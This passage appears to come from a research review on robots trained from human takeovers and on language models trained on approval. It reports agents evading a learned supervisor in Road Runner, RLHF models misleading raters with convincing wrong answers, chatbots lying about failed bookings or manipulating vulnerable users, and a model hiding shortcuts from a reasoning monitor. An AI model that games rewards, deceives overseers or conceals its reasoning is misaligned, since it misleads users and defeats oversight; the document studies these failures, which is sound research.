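Pronovost and colleagues compared RLIF with their own method, RIFT, under more tolerant operators. They used a lunar lander, a two-legged walker and a half-cheetah, a flat simulated animal that runs on two legs. The operator was a program that could only trigger an emergency stop. In most experiments it stopped the robot if an action fell short of the best one by more than a threshold, so raising the threshold made the operator more tolerant. The prior policies had learned by imitating an expert, with varying success. Tests took place without the operator.

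RLIF did well with strict operators but did worse as operators became more tolerant. RIFT improved on its prior policy over most of the range, and its advantage was largest when the operator was tolerant and the prior policy was good.

In other experiments, Pronovost and colleagues wrote the operator's rule by hand. They plotted an expert's flights in the lander and marked regions that the expert never entered, such as fast descent close to the ground. The program stopped the lander whenever it entered one of these regions. Policies trained with RLIF stayed away from the ground, as expected, since hovering did not trigger the rule. RIFT's policies landed, but under rules based on horizontal motion, some of them crashed into the ground. The prior policy helped the lander attempt the task but did not prevent every fault that the rules failed to cover.

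Some versions of the rule stopped the lander even when it descended as the expert did. Policies trained with RLIF then avoided stops by giving up on landing. RIFT's policies instead approached the pad more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy, and circled back for a second attempt if the first one failed. The lander could reduce stops by doing its job more gently, whereas the arm in the earlier cup example could not, and training it against an operator who interrupted good work eventually made it hover. An operator who is too strict may therefore do little harm in tasks that the robot can do more cautiously.

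The half-cheetah's failure was less obvious. With RLIF it bounced up and down while moving slowly forward, and with RIFT it ran faster and more efficiently. The bouncing robot would pass a test of forward movement alone, but its low speed shows that it was doing the task poorly.

### Late, missed and mistaken stops

Pronovost and colleagues then made the programmed operator less reliable in several ways. The table shows how often the trained policy succeeded at its task.

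| Operator | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | 62% | 99% |
| Stops 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Stops 16 steps late | 39% | 99% |
| Stops 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses no faults | 66% | 99% |
| Misses a fault on 80% of steps | 31% | 99% |
| Misses a fault on 99% of steps | 20% | 95% |
| Wrongly stops 90% of good attempts | 67% | 91% |
| Wrongly stops 99% of good attempts | 59% | 61% |

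RLIF's results are noisy, with margins of around 20 percentage points in most rows, so the rise between 8 and 16 steps is probably noise. The drop at 32 steps is much larger than those margins, and at 64 steps the success rate was still only 2%. This shows that late takeovers alone can ruin training with a constant penalty, which supports Li and colleagues' explanation for their parked car. The operator of the Sirius system needed about 15 steps to react, so a delay of this order is not unusual, although steps differ in length between robots.

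Missed faults barely reduce RIFT's performance, but the test offers only limited reassurance about robots with inattentive operators. The program that simulates the operator misses faults at random, independently at each step, so even with a 99% chance of a miss per step, a fault that lasts 100 steps has a 63% chance of causing a stop. The misses are also equally likely for every kind of fault. As Pronovost and colleagues point out, this shrinks all penalties by the same factor and so leaves the order of good and bad behaviours unchanged. The experiment did not include an operator with a fixed blind spot, such as one who never sees cracks on the far side of a cup.

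False alarms hurt RIFT more. A false alarm ends the attempt, so if the operator interrupts almost every good attempt, the policy gets little experience of the task's later stages. When the operator wrongly stopped 99% of good attempts, RIFT's advantage over RLIF disappeared.

RIFT also made no meaningful difference to a prior policy trained on the takeover penalty alone, no matter how much weight RIFT placed on that prior. The policy already succeeded in nearly half of its attempts, so it had learned something about the task from avoiding takeovers.

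The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to RLIF. Pronovost and colleagues' version of RLIF is their own algorithm with the weight on the prior policy set to zero. It starts from the prior policy, but nothing keeps it close to that policy, and the emergency stop never adds an operator's actions to the data. The original RLIF could also learn from the steps the operator controlled, and the results with random takeovers suggest that such examples help. The experiments therefore isolate the effect of penalising takeovers better than they predict how the complete method would perform.

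### A blind spot in an automatic supervisor

In an older experiment, training led an agent to a fixed blind spot in its supervision. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched a learning agent play Atari games for about four and a half hours and blocked any action that was about to cause an outcome the researchers had defined as catastrophic. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the supervision.

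In *Road Runner*, a bird flees from a coyote, and the experiment defined a catastrophe as losing a life on the first level. If the bird dies at the right moment, it repeats part of that level, where a learning agent can earn more points than on the second. The agent could therefore raise its score by finding deaths that the Blocker failed to prevent.

The Blocker kept deaths rare for a long time, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without supervision. The agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker presumably failed to detect the danger because this position looks unlike the rest of the game.

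Saunders and colleagues then checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker and spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels. After they retrained the Blocker, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without supervision. Human labeling mistakes had therefore contributed a good deal to the problem.

The comparison with RLIF is limited because the agent was pursuing points as well as avoiding blocks. A policy whose only reward is the takeover penalty gains nothing by dying in a corner. The danger is greater for a robot that also has a task reward, if some faulty behavior increases that reward. For example, a robot rewarded for speed might learn to handle cups roughly wherever its supervisor can't see them.

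Some automatic supervisors had no weakness that training could find. In *Pong*, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. The Blocker prevented this for several agents, including one that Saunders and colleagues had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It also prevented every catastrophe in *Space Invaders*. A supervisor seems easier to evade when the catastrophe can look many different ways.

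Even after the *Pong* agent had mastered the game, it still attempted the forbidden move about once in 100 games. It stopped completely only when the researchers switched off further learning and made it always choose its most probable action. They concluded that the agent was gradually forgetting what it had learned from penalties, because its recent experience contained few of them once it avoided the forbidden zone. While learning continued, the probability of a forbidden action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. A robot policy that keeps learning in the same way could return to an old fault after a long stretch without takeovers.

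### What programmed operators can show

Researchers mostly use programs as operators because people are too slow. In *Pong*, the person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, and about one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, so collecting 120 examples of catastrophes took around four hours. Saunders and colleagues calculate that it would have taken 110 days if the agent had already been good at avoiding catastrophes and caused only one in every 100,000 observations. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would have needed 148 days without a break to watch the 16 million frames that came before the failure in *Road Runner*. Pronovost and colleagues trained each lander for 2.5 million steps, more than 80 times as many as HACO's human supervisor watched.

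Using programs as operators also makes the cause of a failure easier to identify. When the lander stayed in the air, the operator's rule was known, so fatigue or a hidden preference for hovering could be ruled out. Changing only the delay isolated its effect. These experiments give better evidence than a study with people could easily provide on whether reinforcement learning can find the behaviour that a takeover rule permits.

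These simulations are poor evidence of how often policies would avoid takeovers under human supervision, because the researchers chose the rules for the simulated operators. Pronovost and colleagues programmed the lander's operator to ignore hovering, but many people would have lost patience. The operators in RLIF's benchmarks were more discerning than people, since most of them judged each action with a value function that no human operator has. The car that learned to park did so under a human supervisor, so that result is important despite the small number of runs.

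People can also change during training, unlike the programmed operators, which followed the same rule throughout. In the experiments with the rule-based driving model, Huang and colleagues recorded how often the system rated the person's action above the one the rules recommended. For experienced supervisors, the share stayed between 60% and 70%. For novices, it began at a similar level and fell almost to zero after about 25,000 steps, which is well under an hour of driving. Huang and colleagues suspect fatigue or inconsistency, but the ratings came from the system's own value estimates, which were also changing.

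## Studies with human operators and physical robots

The best evidence against the worry comes from RLIF itself. Luo and colleagues trained a real robot arm with a human operator on two tasks, using a reward based only on takeovers, and the arm did not end up idle in either. In the first task, it had to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, working from camera images. It reached a 100% success rate after six rounds of practice and training, which took about 20 minutes including resets and pauses. In the second, it had to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open, and it reached 95% after seven rounds.

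Each figure comes from 20 test attempts. Twenty successes out of 20 are consistent with a true success rate as low as 83%, and 19 out of 20 with one as low as 75%. Even those rates are far higher than hovering could achieve, so the result is solid for these two tasks.

The conditions favoured RLIF, though. An attempt lasted at most five seconds, so the operator could watch it closely, and taking over required only a touch of the mouse. The operator stepped in whenever the arm seemed to be performing poorly, not only when there was danger. It was also easy to see whether the peg was in the hole or the cloth was open, and an operator would have noticed at once if the arm hung still for two of its five seconds. Takeovers were therefore highly informative, and Pronovost and colleagues found in simulation that RLIF does well when they are.

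The scoring, like the tasks, was simple. An attempt counted as a success even if the peg scraped hard against the board on its way in, so all 20 successful attempts could have had faults of that kind.

Korkmaz and Bıyık left RLIF out of a later comparison on a real arm because the imitation methods had done somewhat better in simulation. They had compared RLIF with their own method, MILE, on four simulated tasks with only a small number of attempts. RLIF tied with MILE on peg insertion but was otherwise unreliable, possibly because it had too little data. In a drawer-opening task, it did worse than MILE even when it also had five expert demonstrations.

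### When people take over

RLIF's success depends on what makes an operator step in, which Teegavarapu and colleagues studied directly. Eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely supervised a simulated arm on three pick-and-place and assembly tasks, watching two camera views and taking over with a 3D mouse. The study produced 24 training runs, about 2,000 attempts and about 200,000 transitions. The arm learned from a task reward with no penalty for takeovers, so the study examines how operators behave, not how a takeover penalty affects a policy.

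To measure progress, Teegavarapu and colleagues needed a standard that did not depend on the operators. For each task they trained a strong reference policy and its value function, V\*. Reward came only with success, so V\*(s) is roughly γ^d, where *d* is the number of steps the best policy would still need. Progress over the last *k* steps is then

V\*(s₍t₎) − V\*(s₍t−k₎)

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the arm is 100 steps from success, so the state has a value of 0.37. If the arm moves ten steps closer, the value rises to 0.40. If it hovers for ten steps, the value stays at 0.37. If it knocks the object away and now needs 130 steps, the value falls to 0.27.

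They first looked at single actions, dividing the value of the robot's action by the value of the best action in the same state. This ratio was nearly the same whether or not people took over. Progress distinguished the two cases much better. The value had typically levelled off or dropped before a takeover, and progress was lower before takeovers than elsewhere for all eight participants.

People could still be responding to bad actions, since they seem to react to the total of many small losses. A single step of hovering sets the robot back so little that the ratio barely changes, even while the arm wastes ten seconds, but the progress measure adds up these losses. The instructions may also have contributed. The paper describes the participants as intervening when they judged the robot unsuccessful or "making insufficient progress", and if they had been told to do so in similar words, the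 finding partly reflects those instructions.

The delay complicates RLIF, which penalises the last action before a takeover, because in these data that action was usually no worse than the robot's other actions. *ValueFormer* (2026), a method for detecting robot failures as they happen, corrects for the delay with hand-set time windows. It starts the "bad" label 1.5 seconds before the takeover and excludes the preceding 3.5 seconds from the calculation as ambiguous. Such labels are noisier than manual ones, so only a fifth of its training frames are labelled this way.

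Both RLIF's theory and MILE assume that operators take over when their own action would be better than the robot's. In the data from Teegavarapu and colleagues, the operator's action was better in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant, and about 30% of takeovers left the robot further from success than before. A takeover is therefore weak evidence that the operator knew a better next move, though it is still decent evidence that the last few seconds went badly.

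### A model of the takeover rule

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned their finding into a simple model of the operator:

P(takeover) = α if V\*(s₍t₎) − V\*(s₍t−k₎) < δ, and β otherwise

Here δ is the threshold below which progress counts as stalled. They chose *k* and δ by trying many combinations, with *k* between 1 and 32 steps, and used the same setting for every person and task. They set α and β from how often people intervened. They then tested the model on held-out human data and compared it with a model that reacts to single poor actions and one that takes over at random.

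| Model of the operator | Predicted takeovers that happened | Actual takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Poor single action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The progress model is the best of the three, but more than four in five of the takeovers it predicts do not happen. The random row implies that people took over on about 8.4% of steps. That would mean the progress model marked about 29% of steps as stalled, and that people took over on 17.5% of those steps and 4.6% of the others. People were thus nearly four times as likely to take over on steps marked as stalled. For the single-action model, the ratio is only about 1.6.

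This works against a policy that hovers, because in the earlier cup example hovering stops being the better strategy once it leads to sufficiently more takeovers than careful work, after allowing for the delay. If each stalled step had an independent 17.5% chance of a takeover, the operator would interrupt 85% of hovering attempts within ten steps. The real figure is probably lower, because an operator who tolerates one stalled step is likely to tolerate the next.

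The model did better at predicting which training methods work. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six methods by final success under human supervision, then repeated the training with each programmed operator in place of the people. The progress model produced the same ranking as the human operators, and the other two did not. Six methods can be ordered in 720 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck, and the model had been fitted to the timing of takeovers, not to the rankings. Still, the human ranking came from four people and two tasks, and a few more runs could have changed the order of methods with similar scores.

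The choice of programmed operator affected the other methods' results. HG-DAgger, which imitates corrections, performed better with a programmed operator that evaluated single actions than with people. Most of RLIF's benchmarks used that kind of operator, so their scores may poorly predict how the methods compare under human supervision.

### RLIF with human supervisors in simulation

The ranking with human operators came from 48 training runs, in which four people each supervised all six methods on two simulated tasks. Each run lasted 8,000 steps on the easier task, lifting an object, and 12,000 on the other task, which involved a can. RLIF failed to learn in that many steps. HG-DAgger made some progress, and the paper's own method, Q-OIL, which includes a bonus for takeover steps, did best.

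RLIF's failure shouldn't be counted as a case of takeover avoidance, because HIL also failed, and it learns from a task reward with no takeover penalty. Both methods most likely failed because reinforcement learning needed more data than the budget allowed. The success rates also don't show whether the RLIF policies hovered, wandered or kept dropping things.

RLIF's success on the real arm may have more to do with the length of the attempts than with the budget. Attempts on the real arm lasted at most 50 steps, whereas one of the two simulated tasks took around 400. With RLIF's discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 400 steps away is reduced to less than 2% of its original size. The budget alone doesn't explain the success, because twenty minutes at ten commands a second allows at most 12,000 steps, and resets took up some of that time.

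Teegavarapu and colleagues also worked with physical robots, including a two-armed one that had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. They compared Q-OIL with a method that combined imitation and reinforcement learning, and neither method penalised takeovers.

| Bottle task | Imitation plus reinforcement learning | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers during training | 36 | 17 |
| Share of steps under human control | 25.2% | 18.1% |
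| Test attempts completed | 0% | 50% |

Fewer takeovers coincided with better task performance here, as they did in a task that involved pouring coffee beans. The number of takeovers fell by more than half, but the share of steps under human control fell by just over a quarter. If the runs were about equally long, each takeover with Q-OIL lasted roughly 50% longer. RLIF's penalty ignores how long a takeover lasts, so it would reflect only the drop in the number of takeovers.

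### Motion that only looks like progress

When operators intervene because progress has stalled, a policy is unlikely to avoid takeovers by doing nothing. It may be more successful if it keeps moving without advancing the task. For example, the cup arm could pick up a cup, turn it, set it down and grip it again until time runs out. An operator might mistake this for careful work and let it continue.

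The study by Teegavarapu and colleagues did not test how people react to false progress, when an arm looks busy but gets no closer to finishing the task. The study measured progress with a value function trained for the task, so an arm that moved busily to no effect counted as stalled. The participants had only the camera views, but on short tabletop tasks their judgement will usually match the value function, because anyone can see whether the can is getting closer to its destination. A test would have needed situations in which the arm looked busy while its value stayed flat. The policies also had no takeover penalty pushing them towards such behaviour.

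The closest evidence comes from a study of a simulated search-and-rescue robot. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people watch a tracked robot explore four tunnel systems. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same behaviour. Participants could intervene once per tunnel system by giving the robot a new waypoint, which ended that run.

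In three of the four systems, the robot eventually got stuck. Most participants judged the robot by its movement, and novices in particular looked for obvious signs such as stopping, being close to an obstacle or returning to places it had already been. In the fourth system, the robot did not get stuck. The planned failure was that, near the end of the mission, it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter new one. Only a few participants recognised and corrected this.

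That fits the idea that useless motion draws fewer takeovers than standing still, but the study's design makes it weak evidence. A run ended as soon as someone stepped in, so anyone who intervened before the wrong turn never saw it. At least one participant seems to have done this, since they explained their decision in this system by saying the robot was stuck against a wall. Few people may therefore have watched the robot take the old tunnel and been content with it.

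The same participant had waited 10 to 20 seconds to see whether the robot would free itself. On an arm that takes ten commands a second, discounting would remove most of the penalty for a takeover that late. Novices stepped in earlier than the other participants, while experienced operators gave the robot more time to recover. Experience accounted for about 10% of the variation in timing, and the choice of tunnel system for about 31%. An experienced operator may therefore penalize a stalled policy less than a beginner would. However, only five participants were experienced, and the robot explored no more ground after a novice's help than when it was left alone.

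### Competence and legibility

Operators also adjust to their robot. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, using a real arm and 60 participants. The arm put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour, and participants corrected it by pushing it. The arm followed a script and everyone received the full payment, but participants believed that it was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often.

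Each participant supervised 64 placements by one version of the robot. The competent version would have got 75% of them right without help, and the incompetent version 25%. Half of the planned failures ended in a hole of the wrong colour and half missed the holes altogether. The arm also moved in one of three ways:

- Predictable motion took a short, efficient path.
- Legible motion exaggerated the path so that an observer could tell early which hole the arm was heading for.
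- Illegible motion started towards holes that the arm was not going to use.

The study had six groups of ten people. Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the competent robot and correct it later, but found the opposite for predictable and legible motion.

| Motion | Time before correction, competent robot | Time before correction, incompetent robot | Path remaining, competent robot | Path remaining, incompetent robot |
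|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 13.5 s | 14.3 s | 14.2% | 4.6% |
| Legible | 13.6 s | 14.8 s | 16.1% | 4.4% |

The differences in time are a little under half a standard deviation, and the differences in remaining path are about three quarters of one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a good robot and give a bad one the benefit of the doubt. They treat every correction as independent in their tests, although each participant made many, so the differences are less certain than the reported p-values imply.

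Each participant saw only one level of competence, so the study did not test whether the same person becomes stricter as a robot improves. If they do, the takeover rule changes during training, whereas most of the theory assumes that it stays fixed. Operators would take over from a poor policy at the last moment, when takeovers are least useful for locating the mistake. Later, the number of takeovers would fall more slowly than the robot's faults, making the policy look worse than it is.

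The study also measured how often people interrupt good work, which matters for RIFT. Participants corrected 9.8% of the placements that the competent robot would have got right, compared with 2.0% for the incompetent one. In the cup example, interrupting 5% of careful attempts was enough to make hovering the best choice if hovering drew no takeovers. Participants varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points for the competent robot, so a few must have interrupted good work far more often than average.

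Legibility had no significant effect on how accurately people corrected the robot. This is mildly reassuring because it gives no sign that a policy could avoid corrections by making its goal harder to read. But with ten people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

### Task quality when nobody steps in

No published study appears to have measured how well a physical robot trained on takeovers does its task while the operator is not intervening. Such a study would be the most direct test for takeover avoidance outside simulation. Luo and colleagues scored finished policies on whole attempts. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's study with ten people, the takeover rate was around 30% to 40%, so the robot operated without intervention much of the time. The participants rated the policy after watching it, but nobody scored the periods without intervention separately.

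Wang and colleagues came closest, because their script determined which placements would fail if nobody intervened. However, their figures for missed failures contradict each other. According to the paper, people did not correct 11.3% of the incompetent robot's failures, and failures made up 4.1% of the placements they left alone. The incompetent robot had 48 planned failures in 64 placements. Missing 11.3% of them would leave about 5 failures among some 21 uncorrected placements, which is about a quarter, not 4.1%.

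The numbers are consistent if the paper has swapped the labels of the two measures. The number of corrections supports this explanation, because people corrected the incompetent robot 47 times on average and would have corrected it only about 43 times if they had missed 11.3% of its failures. With the labels swapped back, the results are as follows.

| Measure, with labels exchanged | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
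|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Uncorrected placements that were failures | 11.3% | 2.8% |

This reverses the paper's conclusion that people withhold more of the necessary corrections from an incompetent robot. They would instead have left a larger share of the competent robot's failures uncorrected, as Wang and colleagues originally predicted. A lack of correction would still be a better sign of success with the competent robot, because it had far fewer failures.

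Even on this reading, people overlooked some failures that were in plain view, though the task's goals were obvious and money was apparently at stake. A miss rate of 4% to 7% would do little harm to training if it applied equally to every kind of failure. But the rates combine shapes put in the wrong hole with shapes that missed the holes, so we can't tell from them whether people overlooked one kind more often. The robot was also scripted, so it could not have shifted towards whichever kind people overlooked more.

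## What language models trained on human approval show

Nobody seems to have scored a physical robot's work during periods without a takeover, but researchers have made a similar comparison for language models by checking whether the answers people accept are correct. These models learn from approval, which differs in several ways from the absence of a takeover, so the results apply only partly to robots.

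Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People look at two outputs, A and B, and choose the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give each output a score *r* that predicts those choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If raters choose output A over output B in 73% of comparisons, A's score should be about one point higher than B's. Engineers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs with high scores. The scores come from a reward model because training needs far more judgements than people can supply. The method therefore relies on the reward model to stand in for the raters, and on the raters' opinions to stand in for the truth.

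### The hand that seemed to grasp

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an early failure of this kind. In 2017, a team trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by showing a person pairs of video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. The person saw the scene from only one angle, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The team fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

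This resembles the cup that cracks on the side facing away from the operator, with two differences. The person compared clips and would have preferred a hand that seemed to grasp over a motionless one, so training favoured appearing to succeed over doing nothing. The task also ended with the grasp. If the hand had needed to lift and carry the object, the person would soon have seen that the hand was empty.

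### Answers that convinced raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect with human raters on two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

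Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one built from general preferences between chatbots and one from judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study found that raters mostly relied on a few simple tests. In the table, "before" and "after" mean before and after RLHF.

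| Training | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after | Raters' errors, before | Raters' errors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong more than half the time, even though they could consult the passage.

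The trained model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Its wrong programs often passed every test the raters wrote, while the original model's typically failed the first one. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, against 58.3% for the original model's, yet it was the one the rater judged correct. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so raters relied more on their tests. They spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't being careless.

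### What the training set-up contributed

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) reports problems in the code behind these results. During training, the code cut the language model's passages so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model saw the question, the two answers and the argument but not the passage, so it couldn't have recognised the right answer. In the paper's reruns, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time and optimised the argument rather than the answer.

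They then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both networks the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it ended at about 50% in the original experiment.

When they kept the newer model but again hid the passage from the reward model and cut it short for the language model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They conclude that reward hacking had already disappeared in this run, because they define it narrowly as a rising reward with falling accuracy. But their remarks suggest that the reward still rose, and Wen and colleagues set out to study cases where reward rises and accuracy stays flat. Takeover avoidance is the robot counterpart of this pattern, since it requires only that takeovers fall without a matching improvement at the task.

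The programming result is less affected. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people. They report that the original team considers the limited information part of the design, since real raters also see only part of what matters.

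The raters did approve more wrong answers, so the dispute is about how ordinary the conditions that produced such a model were. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that models learn to persuade when the judge can't see the truth and the model can't easily reach it. When better answers were within reach, the models learned to give them. Something similar may explain why Luo and colleagues' arm learned to insert pegs so well from takeovers alone. The operator could see whether the peg was in the hole, and the arm could learn to put it there. A robot with little room to improve, under an operator who can't see its faults, would be more likely to learn to avoid takeovers without doing the task well.

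### Thumbs up from users

Carroll also co-led a study of a riskier source of approval, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that chatbot users give. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small, safety-trained model on ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

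In one scenario, the user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly if it mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as though it had never tried to book. Lang and colleagues had predicted this kind of result for raters who see only part of what happened.

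Williams and colleagues then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings, but it relied more on steering users away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The simulated lunar lander did something similar when it avoided emergency stops by staying off the ground. Both policies avoided situations where they would have failed visibly.

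In another scenario, users asked for something like therapy. Even when only 2% of them rewarded harmful advice, the chatbot learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while it answered the rest appropriately. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved its scores on those tests but barely reduced the harmful advice.

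Language models played all the users in these experiments, so the results are better evidence of which behaviours training can find than of how often real people reward them. A milder form of this behaviour soon appeared in a product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the model had become far too agreeable, endorsing users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Tests before the release had gone well, and users who tried the new version seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

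OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the incident doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. It does show how approval can fail as a check on a model trained for approval, since users in the trial liked the new version partly because of the fault. An engineer who trains a robot on takeovers and then counts takeovers to decide whether to release it would run the same risk.

### Penalising what the grader can see

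More recent evidence comes from Google. Language models now commonly write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. For Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the company analysed a small existing training run to estimate what happens when training acts on this reasoning too. The run did not contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main findings:

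- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Training on the reasoning therefore probably caused the drop in open discussion. It may not have caused the rise in shortcuts, since ordinary training can also cause such a rise.

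The 61% figure overstates how much the model hid. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number taken silently rose from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The model may have mentioned shortcuts more briefly, or stopped writing about ones it considered and rejected. Even so, anyone judging progress by the wording alone would have seen a large improvement while the model was taking more shortcuts.

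A calculation shows how a penalty for visible shortcuts can have this effect. Suppose a shortcut always earns a reward of 1 for passing the tests, and the penalty for being caught is 2. Suppose also that the grader catches 90% of the shortcuts that the model writes about but only 20% of the others.

| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Shortcut that the model writes about | −0.8 |
| Shortcut that it doesn't mention | 0.6 |
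| Honest attempt that succeeds 30% of the time | 0.3 |
| Honest attempt that succeeds 70% of the time | 0.7 |

The penalty removes open shortcuts in either case, but honest work replaces them only if it succeeds more than 60% of the time. A larger penalty would help because the grader still catches some silent shortcuts, but no penalty would be large enough if it caught none.

Models can also easily learn to stay silent about shortcuts, since they only have to leave something out. In Google's run, the model already left about one shortcut in nine unmentioned. To give up shortcuts, it would have to learn to solve the problem, which may take much longer or be beyond its ability.

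A robot arm's visible movements before a fault are the closest thing it has to written reasoning. If an arm wobbles before it sets a cup down too hard, the operator has time to step in. If it doesn't wobble, the cup lands before anyone can react, and a takeover may no longer prevent anything. Penalizing takeovers could therefore teach the arm to stop wobbling but still set the cup down too hard. This is an extrapolation from language models, and the robot experiments described so far did not look for this effect.

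Written reasoning can also mislead when nobody penalises it. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, training did not use the reasoning, yet the model's reasoning came to justify whatever earned good ratings, usually by appealing to the user's well-being. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports misleading reasoning in experiments that added a penalty for departing from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence that RIFT also uses. The model still learned to cheat, but its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. A likely explanation is that the original model would have written honest-sounding reasoning, so the trained model avoided most of the penalty by keeping that reasoning and changing only what it needed to cheat.

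The same could happen with RIFT, which adds up a penalty for departing from the prior policy over all steps. Making an action certain when the prior policy would have chosen it 1% of the time adds a penalty of log 100, or about 4.6. With a weight of ω = 0.1, that becomes 0.46, and it applies only once if the arm changes a single step. Ignoring discounting, the change is worthwhile if it avoids a takeover that would otherwise have happened more than 46% of the time. The penalty therefore discourages hovering for a whole attempt more than it discourages a brief change at a moment when the operator can't react.

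### Where silence is a weaker signal than approval

Training on comparisons and training on takeovers both reward what a person accepts, but avoiding a takeover is easier than winning a comparison. Suppose a rater compares a clip of the arm placing a cup with one of it hovering, and prefers the first 95% of the time. The reward model would then score placing about 2.9 points higher. An operator only decides whether to stop the arm, so hovering can earn as much reward as placing the cup, or more, which makes idleness a greater danger than it is with comparisons.

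Thumbs-up ratings fall in between, because the user judges one conversation at a time. They give a model more opportunity to avoid the task, as when the chatbot talked users out of booking. But that chatbot could not make bookings, so the experiment doesn't show that it would have done the same if it had been able to make them.

Not intervening also takes no effort. A rater who stops paying attention still has to choose between outputs, and if the choices are random, they favour neither output on average. An operator who stops paying attention gives every action RLIF's highest reward. This does the most harm when attention depends on what the robot is doing, for example if operators look away during slow, uneventful motion. A policy can then reduce its penalties by making its mistakes during such motion.

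Operators also have only a few seconds, while the raters in Wen and colleagues' study had three or ten minutes and could go back over the material. Those raters still approved many wrong outputs. However, it is usually easier to see whether a cup is tilting than to find a flaw in a program, so the raters' error rates are a poor guide to how often operators miss faults.

A takeover can also prevent anyone from learning that it was unnecessary. A rater sees how an episode ended, but when an operator stops an arm that would have placed a cup safely, nobody sees it succeed, and the log records a fault. An overcautious operator therefore gets little feedback that would correct the habit, and training discourages actions that would have worked.

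The number of people giving feedback also matters. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its output, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. Robot studies often use a single operator for a whole training run, as Sirius and HACO did. The policy doesn't need to identify that person, because every takeover it learns from reflects their habits and blind spots. If several operators took turns, faults that only one of them missed would still draw takeovers from the others. A policy could then exploit one operator's blind spots only if its observations gave some clue to who was watching, such as how that person had steered during an earlier takeover.

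### Where takeovers are safer

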